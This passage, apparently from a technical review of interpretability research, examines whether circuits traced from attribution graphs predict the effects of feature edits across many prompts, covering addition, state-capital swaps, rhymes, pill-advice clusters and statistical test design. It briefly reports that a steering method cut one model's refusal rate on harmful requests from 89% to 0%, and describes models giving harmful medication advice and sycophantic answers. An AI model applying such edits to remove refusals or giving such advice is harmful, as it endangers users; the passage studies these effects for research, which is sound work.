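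In a language model, however, there may be too many useful connections for any filter to leave a readable circuit. Turner and colleagues' one-layer model has about 331 million virtual weights. Removing the 70% with the least estimated effect on the output raised its loss by only about 0.01, from 3.38, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. But the remaining 15% is about 50 million connections, many times the model's 2.9 million parameters. In a random sample of the virtual weights, nearly half improved predictions on average, though most of these did so only slightly. The researchers therefore doubt that a better ranking would help much, and suggest looking for different units that describe the same model with fewer connections.

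Another approach is to treat large weights as guesses and check them by running the model. In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) did this with per-layer transcoders for three open models. They used unusually large weights to list tokens that should activate each feature, then gave the model each token on its own. This confirmed a description for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B.

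In Gemma, one late feature is active on forms of the word "all". The tokens with the largest direct weights to it were "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activated it. A strong connection to it from an earlier "all" feature was more reliable, and also appeared in an attribution graph for a sentence containing the word. The low percentages show that researchers can currently explain few features in this way from weights alone. They don't mean that all the other connections are interference, because single tokens are a poor test of features that depend on context.

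### Every sum of two numbers below 100

The most successful global circuit so far is for small-number addition. Ameisen and colleagues ran all 10,000 prompts "calc: a+b=" with a and b from 0 to 99. They recorded each feature's activation at the equals sign, which gave a 100-by-100 grid for each feature. They kept only features that were active on at least ten prompts and calculated the virtual weights between them. Their published map for the 18-layer model contains 2,931 features, and they found similar families of features in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

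Most of the connections made sense when the grids of the two features were compared. The connections form a more general version of the graph for 36 + 59. Features for a single operand feed lookup features, which respond to a combination such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. The lookup features then feed features for properties of the sum. For instance, features that promote answers ending in 5 receive input from lookup features for 6 + 9 and for 7 + 8.

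There is a mathematical reason to expect the lookup step. If a feature reads the two operands directly, its preactivation is a function of the first number plus a function of the second. Writing f(a, b) for that preactivation,

f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

because both sides contain the same four terms. A feature for "the sum is 5" would have to be above its threshold on 1 + 4 and on 2 + 3. The left side would then be more than twice the threshold, so the feature would also be active on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, where the sum isn't 5. A general sum feature therefore needs an intermediate step. The argument applies to any pair of numbers, so it gives a reason to expect lookup features well beyond the sums that anyone has traced.

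Restricting the domain helps because it removes most of the pairs of features that could interfere. With 2,931 features there are at most about 4.3 million connections, compared with up to 50 trillion in a CLT with 10 million features. Some interference can remain, since the lookup features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8 both belong to the domain but shouldn't be active on the same sum. However, researchers can use the grids to check exactly which features are ever active together on these prompts, without relying on a sample of text.

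The grids also prevent labelling mistakes. When Ameisen and colleagues had only ordinary text to examine, they mistook a 6 + 9 lookup feature for one that represents any sum ending in 5, because a 5 tended to come next. For 27 + 48, a feature for sums ending in 5 should be active, but the 6 + 9 lookup feature should be inactive. Nobody can list every harmful request in a grid, so similar mistakes are much harder to catch among features related to refusal.

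The circuit gives testable predictions for sums that nobody has traced. On 16 + 29, suppressing the 6 + 9 lookup features should disturb the final 5 of "45" but leave the approximate size of the answer intact. On 27 + 48, ablating the same features should have no effect, even though the answer also ends in 5. Suppressing a feature for sums ending in 5 should affect both answers, if its grid shows it is active on both. The virtual weights alone aren't enough to predict the effect of changing a feature on an operand's token, because attention has to carry that change to the equals sign.

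Ameisen and colleagues reported interventions on only one addition prompt, 36 + 59. The other prompts in the grid show when features are active, and the virtual weights show how the CLT connects them, but neither shows how the original model would respond if someone changed those features. The global circuit is therefore well supported as a description of the CLT, but its predictions about the original model are almost untested.

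Dunefsky and colleagues had come closer to intervening across a whole domain, though a smaller one. They studied the year-comparison task in GPT2-small that Goodfire later traced, using prompts with all 100 two-digit starting years. They replaced one MLP layer with its transcoder and kept only the features whose activity varied most across these prompts. A handful of features recovered most of the model's preference for later years, and sets of fewer than 24 features did better than the same number of neurons. Adding the 24th feature, which promotes all years about equally, sharply reduced performance. They tested which features matter for the task, but not whether the weights between them predict the effect of changing one.

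## Whether edits chosen from a few graphs work across many prompts

In the Texas-to-California swap, features traced on the Oakland question worked on the Dallas one, but the two questions were almost identical.

A rhyming experiment by Lindsey and colleagues was a harder test, because the edit had to affect a whole line of verse. After a line ending in "grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku planned to end the next one with "rabbit". Intervening on the features for the planned word changed both the last word and the words leading up to it, so that the new ending fitted.

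A researcher who wants to reuse such an edit can steer the same features on new prompts, or look for features that play the same role there. Steering the same features requires no further search, but it fails if they are specific to the original prompt. Looking for equivalent features requires a rule for deciding which ones play the same role, and that rule may be wrong.

### Replacing one answer with another

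Birardi and Paulo looked for equivalent features using 44,596 interventions on Gemma-2-2B. They traced a question like the Dallas one for a city in each of the fifty states and sorted the features into labelled groups using fixed rules. To change the model's answer from Indiana's capital to Minnesota's, for example, they suppressed the labelled features from the Indiana graph and added the corresponding features from the Minnesota graph, by default at 20 times their original activation. They let attention respond to the change.

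The fifty states give 2,450 ordered pairs. Three smaller domains had questions about a character's author, the founder of the company behind a product, and the first name of a painting's artist. A swap succeeded if the target answer appeared in a continuation of about ten tokens. The matching rules were lenient and were the same for every method.

Each question has features for the thing it names (the city), for the intermediate step (the state) and for the answer (the capital). The researchers tried steering each of these groups alone, in pairs and all together. When a swap still failed, they searched for a better steering strength. The table shows how much each choice contributed.

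| Success rate | States | Books | Products | Paintings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three groups, default strength | 31.4% | 6.7% | 23.5% | 4.4% |
| Best combination for the whole domain, default strength | 43.6% | 66.7% | 34.1% | 6.7% |
| Best combination for each pair, default strength | 69.8% | 76.7% | 41.7% | 13.3% |
| Best combination and strength for each pair | 72.8% | 77.8% | 41.7% | 18.9% |
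| Random features, best of several attempts | 0.7% | 0.0% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Features ranked by influence, best strength | 4.2% | 4.4% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The main published figure for states is 72.8%, where a pair counts as a success if any of the combinations and strengths the researchers tried worked. This means an effective edit usually existed among those tried. The figure doesn't measure how often anyone predicted the outcome, because nobody knew beforehand which combination would work for which pair.

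The second row of the table is closer to a forecast. For states, editing the state and capital groups but not the city group worked best. The equivalent choice was also best for books and products, so someone who had learned this rule from the states could have picked those edits in advance and succeeded in 66.7% of cases for books and 34.1% for products. For paintings, the rule would have worked only 1.1% of the time. Birardi and Paulo explain the rule by saying that the features for the named thing, such as the city, represent what the model reads, while the other two groups represent what it should produce.

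The success rates reported for the random sets, which matched the labelled sets layer by layer, aren't fully consistent. One table gives 4.6% in the states domain without any search. The rate for the best of several attempts should be at least that high, but the reported figure is lower. Both figures are far below the 31.4% for the labelled sets, so the inconsistency doesn't affect the conclusion that the labels carry information.

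The comparison with features chosen by influence is less fair. For each pair, the researchers took the most influential features until their total influence matched that of the labelled set. The search could then adjust only the strength, not the combination of features. A side experiment shows how much this matters. The researchers tried to change the other 49 states' capitals to Austin, and the 100 most influential features from the Dallas graph succeeded for six states, or 12%. In an earlier version, those features kept their labels, so the search could choose among combinations, and the success rate was 69%.

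Birardi and Paulo discarded the earlier version because it let the control benefit from their labels. That was right for a control, but the result suggests that selecting features by influence had found many useful ones, and that the labels helped mainly by showing which ones to leave out. The search did need correct labels. With 22 features that a person had chosen and labelled by hand, swaps succeeded for 38 of the 49 states, but for none when the researchers shuffled the labels.

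Removing the old answer was much easier than producing a new one. In the states domain, random sets removed the original capital in 83% of cases and labelled sets in 93%. In the other three domains, random sets removed the original answer more often than labelled sets did. So if suppressing "Texas" at these strengths makes "Austin" less likely, that is weak evidence for a graph, since almost any large disturbance would do the same.

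Some swaps failed because a feature's label described its topic but not its effect. Amplifying the "company" features for Oculus produced "Rift", its product, rather than its founder's name. Amplifying features for Kansas produced Hutchinson, a city in Kansas, rather than Topeka. Other swaps failed because of their strength. A swap from Ohio to Oklahoma produced a fragment of computer code at the default strength but succeeded at a quarter of that strength.

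### Features that change roles between questions

All of these swaps used the wording that the researchers had traced. They also compared features across graphs, which gives some idea of whether an edit would have the same meaning on another prompt. When two graphs in the states domain shared a feature, it belonged to the same labelled group in both 77% of the time. Another 16% of the time, it belonged to the equivalent group for the other answer. For example, 15 features were in the "say Austin" group in the Dallas graph and the "say Sacramento" group in the Oakland graph. Such features probably promote whichever capital the question calls for, so amplifying them on a third question may not produce Austin.

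In the books domain, 40% of shared features seemed to have unrelated roles in the two graphs, although Birardi and Paulo suspect that their keyword matching works poorly on literary names.

They call the features that keep their group the scaffold, and suggest that swaps work better in domains where the scaffold accounts for more of the graph's influence. The evidence for this is thin. Ranking the four domains by scaffold influence and by success rate gives a correlation of 0.8, but a random ordering of four items would give a correlation at least that high one time in six. The 0.8 also comes from success rates for all three groups together. With the best combination and strength for each pair, the correlation is −0.2, because books had the least influential scaffold and the highest success rate.

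### Planned words and rhymes

In its experiments on "a" and "an", *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* traced every example in the dataset, but the researchers read only some of the graphs. From those, they worked out what features for a planned word such as "accountant" look like, and wrote one rule to find them automatically across the whole dataset. A feature qualified if it was active on the last word of the prompt and either promoted the planned word or had that word in at least five of its ten most activating texts.

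Ablating these planning features made "an" less likely when it was the right article. On prompts that a model had got wrong, multiplying the features by five made "an" much more likely, while multiplying random features didn't help. When the right article was "a", neither intervention had much effect, even though about as many planning features were active. The researchers suggest that the features matter mostly when a model has to overcome its general bias toward "a". An edit based on the "accountant" graph would therefore carry over to other prompts that need "an", but it would have little effect on prompts that need "a".

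In a separate test, steering the planning features often made the models produce the planned word but seldom made them produce "a" or "an". Features that helped determine the article on their own prompts apparently could not produce it alone.

The researchers also repeated the rhyming experiment with Qwen-3 models, using a set of 985 first lines on 43 topics. For each couplet, they set the features for the original rhyme to −3 times their value at the end of the first line. They took features for a different rhyme from a randomly chosen couplet and multiplied those by 7. They had found both factors by hand. Models with 8 and 14 billion parameters then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, or up to 60% if a matching vowel counted as success.

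The largest model rhymed about 60% of the couplets without steering. Comparing that rate with the 40% achieved under steering makes the edit look more effective than it was, because the researchers steered only couplets that a model had already rhymed successfully.

Steering Qwen-3 changed the middle of the line as well as its ending, but the new words didn't prepare for the new rhyme. The researchers removed the last word from both the original and the steered line, then had the model complete each one while they steered it towards the new rhyme. The model produced that rhyme about equally often in both cases. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, the words before the rhyme had adapted to it. A forecast for Qwen-3 based on the Claude graphs would have been roughly right about the last word but wrong about the rest of the line.

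One experiment steered features from couplet graphs on untraced text. A small minority of the couplets had features that promoted a specific word before it was due, such as a "night" feature that was active before the phrase "in the night". The researchers steered features like this on 100 inputs from TinyStories, a dataset of simple stories. The models often produced the word, and the larger ones sometimes adapted the phrase around it, as in "had a recurring dream". However, few outputs contained the word, adapted to it and stayed coherent all at once, and the results depended heavily on the steering strength.

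### When attribution gives the wrong sign

Combining many graphs lets researchers check whether the attribution of a group of neurons rises and falls with a behaviour, but that relationship may not predict the effect of an edit. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced neuron circuits in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for about 150 versions of one prompt. The user in the prompt is in a hurry, has five pills left over from breakfast and has forgotten which to take next. The model sometimes recommends taking all five. The rate of harmful answers ranged from 0% to 88.5%, depending on the wording.

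The researchers sorted the neurons from all the graphs into 20 clusters. For each cluster, they calculated the correlation between its attribution and the rate of harmful answers. They then set the activations of the cluster's neurons to zero, or doubled them, on the original prompt. Without either change, 28% of the answers to that prompt were harmful. If the correlations reflected causes, zeroing a negatively correlated cluster should raise this rate, and doubling its activations should lower it.

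| Cluster label | Correlation with harmful answers | Harmful answers when set to zero | Harmful answers when doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | −0.70 | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | +0.71 | 12% | 90% |
| Medication safety deflection | −0.57 | 0% | 38% |
| Urgent medication reminders | −0.41 | 0% | 52% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | +0.24 | 56% | 38% |

The two clusters with the strongest correlations behaved as expected, but the next two had the opposite effect. Setting "medication safety deflection" to zero eliminated harmful answers, although its label and correlation implied that they would become more common. Changing the last cluster in either direction raised the rate of harmful answers. Each figure comes from only 50 answers, so differences of about 10 points may be due to chance, but the larger reversals are too big to be explained that way.

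Arora and colleagues suggest that the "urgent medication reminders" cluster is responsible for following instructions in general. If so, removing it might prevent many other answers as well as the harmful one. There are also two general reasons for caution. A change of wording can affect a cluster and the answer separately, so the two can be correlated without any causal link. And the attributions measured contributions to the highest-scoring next tokens, which isn't the same as contributing to harmful advice.

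Their experiment on state capitals shows that ablating the same cluster can have the same effect on different prompts. They built clusters from the whole dataset and ablated each one on three questions, whose answers were Austin, Sacramento and Atlanta. On all three questions, ablating a cluster for the first word of a capital made the model name the state instead of the capital, with probabilities of 87% or more.

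A cluster labeled "not southern capitals" was less reliable. Ablating it raised the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 98.4%, as expected from its label. But on the Atlanta question, ablating it left the probability of "Atlanta" at 27%, compared with around a third after most of the other ablations, so if anything the cluster supported "Atlanta".

A feature can also have a large attribution but make no difference. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) examines how Gemma3-27B detects that researchers have added a vector for a concept, such as "bread", to its residual stream. When asked whether it notices an injected thought, the model answers "yes" in some trials with an injection and in none without one. The researchers measured how much each transcoder feature directly raised the score of "Yes" relative to "No". This measure is similar to a direct edge to the output in an attribution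 graph, and leaves out influence through other features.

They then reset groups of features to the activations they would have had without the injection. Resetting the 200 features that most strongly promoted "No" reduced the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1% across 100 concepts. These features are usually most active when there is no injection, so resetting them restored the default answer. Resetting the 200 features that most strongly promoted "Yes" made no meaningful difference.

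One possible reason is that the score multiplies a feature's direct effect by its whole activation, while the intervention removes only the part that the injection caused. A feature that promotes "Yes" equally strongly with and without an injection would get a high score, but resetting it would change nothing.

The features for "No" mattered across many concepts, even though different concepts suppressed them through different earlier features. Ablating the highest-ranked of those earlier features reduced detection only modestly. An edit therefore seems more likely to work on other prompts if it targets a point where the paths from different prompts meet. In this task, the paths met late in the model because every concept led to the same choice between "Yes" and "No". By contrast, Birardi and Paulo found that graphs for different state-capital questions shared more features in early layers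 than in late ones, where the features have to produce different answers.

### Edits built from many examples

Choosing an edit from many examples should make it less dependent on any one prompt. Marks and colleagues did this in *Sparse Feature Circuits* with a method called SHIFT. They trained a classifier to recognise professions from biographies in which profession and gender always went together, so the classifier could rely on either. They then identified the features it used, inspected them, and ablated those that seemed to concern gender. On biographies where gender didn't predict profession, the edited classifier relied much less on gender.

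The person choosing the features needed no examples that separated profession from gender, so the result was a successful prediction from the features' labels. But the prediction was about a set of features and didn't test the edges between them.

In *CircuitSteer*, Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce toxicity, anger and sycophancy (here, agreeing with the user's stated preference) in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They built each edit from 80% of a dataset and tested it on 100 other prompts. To build a circuit, they linked SAE features in successive layers that were active together and had similar decoder vectors, then kept the links that were more common on prompts with the target behaviour. The resulting edges are not causal attributions. At each layer in the circuit, the researchers averaged the decoder vectors of the linked features and steered with the result.

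The method lowered the probability of a sycophantic answer by 0.057 in Gemma and 0.156 in Llama. Of the nine methods compared, only this one had an effect of at least 0.02 on every combination of model and dataset while keeping fluency within a set range, though others had larger effects on several combinations. In a separate test on harmful requests, it reduced Llama's refusal rate from 89% to 0%, so such edits can have large effects on other prompts.

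The main results use the best steering strength tried in each case. At one fixed strength, Gemma's toxicity on one dataset fell by 0.075 instead of 0.113, while the reduction in sycophancy barely changed.

It's less clear how much the circuit contributed. On the same toxicity dataset, Gemma's toxicity fell by 0.062 when the researchers replaced the trained SAE with a random projection. Toxicity fell by 0.088, more than with the full method, when they dropped the requirement for similar decoder vectors. On sycophancy in Llama, steering a single layer worked better than steering several. But on sycophancy in Gemma, every simplified version damaged fluency so much that its result didn't count. The random projection also failed on both of the Llama tasks in this comparison. The trained features clearly matter on some tasks, but an edit can work on new prompts even if the circuit used to choose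 it is partly wrong.

Saadatinia and colleagues also measured side effects. On harmless prompts, the median perplexity of Gemma's text (a measure of how unpredictable it is) rose from 27.5 to 30.4, compared with at least 41.8 for a common method that steers one layer. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by about 3 percentage points in both models. These side effects are better evidence of whether an edit is usable than its effect on the target behaviour is.

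### Changing the weights

Steering affects only the runs in which someone applies it, whereas editing a model's weights changes the model for every prompt. The best place to edit may not be where a trace finds the largest effect. In 2023, Hase and colleagues studied causal tracing, which corrupts a prompt and then restores the model's original activations one location at a time to see which ones bring back the answer. They found that it didn't reliably identify the best MLP layer for overwriting a fact, and that editing a layer other than the one it picked out could work well.

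*Circuit-Diff* uses an existing editing method to change one fact in Gemma-2-2B's weights, such as the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome. It traces the same prompt before and after the edit with the same CLT, and looks for features that have appeared or disappeared. This can test whether steering those features reproduces the effect of the edit, but not whether a graph shows which weights to change, because the edit isn't chosen from a graph.

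For 24 edits, the researchers steered the top 5% of the features that had appeared, this time in the unedited model. With the best settings for each set, this typically raised the new answer's score by 9.98 logits relative to the average token, compared with 5.90 for an equal number of features ranked by influence. To lower the old answer's score, they steered the features that had disappeared, but steering features ranked by influence worked about as well or better. All of these tests used the prompt they had traced.

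They also checked how well the CLT still fitted the edited model on other prompts. The graph's replacement score fell by about 0.3 on the edited prompt and also fell on paraphrases of that prompt. It hardly changed on prompts about other subjects with the same answer, such as other sights in Paris. So the CLT becomes less complete on the prompts where the edit takes effect, where a researcher would most want to predict the effects of further interventions.

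Several facts can also share a feature. When the Eiffel Tower moved to Rome, the feature ranked first among those that disappeared was one that promotes French words. The method flagged the same feature for the other French facts in the sample. Ablating it to change one fact about Paris could therefore change answers to other questions about France.

### How to test a forecast fairly

None of these experiments tested predictions made in advance, from a few attribution graphs, about what an edit would do on unfamiliar prompts. A researcher could run such a test on the state-capitals task by tracing five or ten questions, choosing which features to change, and fixing the token positions, layers and steering factor. For each test prompt, they would record the predicted change in the answer's score before running the altered model.

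It seems reasonable to let researchers run the model unedited on each test prompt before they forecast the edit's effect, because this shows whether the chosen features are active. Without that run, they have to assume the features are active, so they should score the two kinds of forecast separately. They should also keep prompts where none of the features are active, since leaving them out would make the edit look more general than it is.

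The test prompts should include templates that played no part in choosing the edit, such as indirect questions, other languages and questions inside longer documents. Putting new cities in the old template is a much weaker test. If the researcher needs to tune the strength or choose between groups of features, they can do so on one set of prompts and measure the final result on another. Birardi and Paulo have released data that would allow a limited version of this split. They noticed that the best combination of groups for a target state was often the same for many source states, so someone could choose the combination using half of the source states and measure its success rate on the other half.

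Controls should get the same number of attempts as the method they are compared with. They should include matched random features, and also features ranked by influence, to show whether the labels add anything. Forecasts also need a control that uses no graph and predicts that the edit's average effect on the traced prompts will hold for every new prompt. If forecasts from the graphs aren't more accurate than this control, the graphs haven't helped to predict the outcome, even if they helped to find an edit that works.

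Researchers also need to predict an edit's side effects. An edit that makes "Austin" less likely might also change the model's answers about the largest city in Texas or the capitals of other states, or its predictions on ordinary text that mentions Dallas. A graph that predicts the drop in "Austin" but misses these other changes is a poor guide to whether the edit is safe to use.

The number of prompts depends on how precise the result has to be. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, treats the result of such a test as an average score over a stated distribution of prompts and a stated distribution of interventions. A result for gentle edits on one template is then clearly not an estimate for strong edits on another. If each test has a score between 0 and 1, and the researcher draws the tests independently, the average will be within ε of its true value with probability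 at least 1 − δ when the number of tests is

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

A researcher needs 738 tests for an estimate within 5 percentage points at 95% confidence, and 185 tests for one within 10 points. By the same formula, the 90 swaps in the books domain give a margin of about 14 points. The real uncertainty is probably larger because those swaps involve only ten characters, each of which appears in many pairs.

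The formula assumes that the researcher chose the number of tests in advance. A researcher who keeps checking the results and stops when they look good will overstate the success rate too often. Asiaee gives wider bounds that stay valid however often the researcher checks. With the simplest version, the margin after 738 tests is about 11 points instead of 5. A version that adapts to how much the scores vary needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests in Asiaee's experiments.

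Researchers may also want to run more tests on prompts where the forecasts have started to fail. This helps them find problems but distorts a simple average. Suppose a tenth of the target prompts are in French, and the forecast fails on 60% of those and 10% of the rest. The overall failure rate is 15%. If the researcher then draws half of the new tests from all the target prompts and half from only the French ones, French prompts make up 55% of the tests and the average failure rate rises to 37.5%. Asiaee corrects for this by weighting each result by its kind of prompt's share of the target distribution divided by that kind's share of the tests. Each French result then counts as 0.18 of a test and each of the others as 2, which brings the expected failure rate back to 15%.
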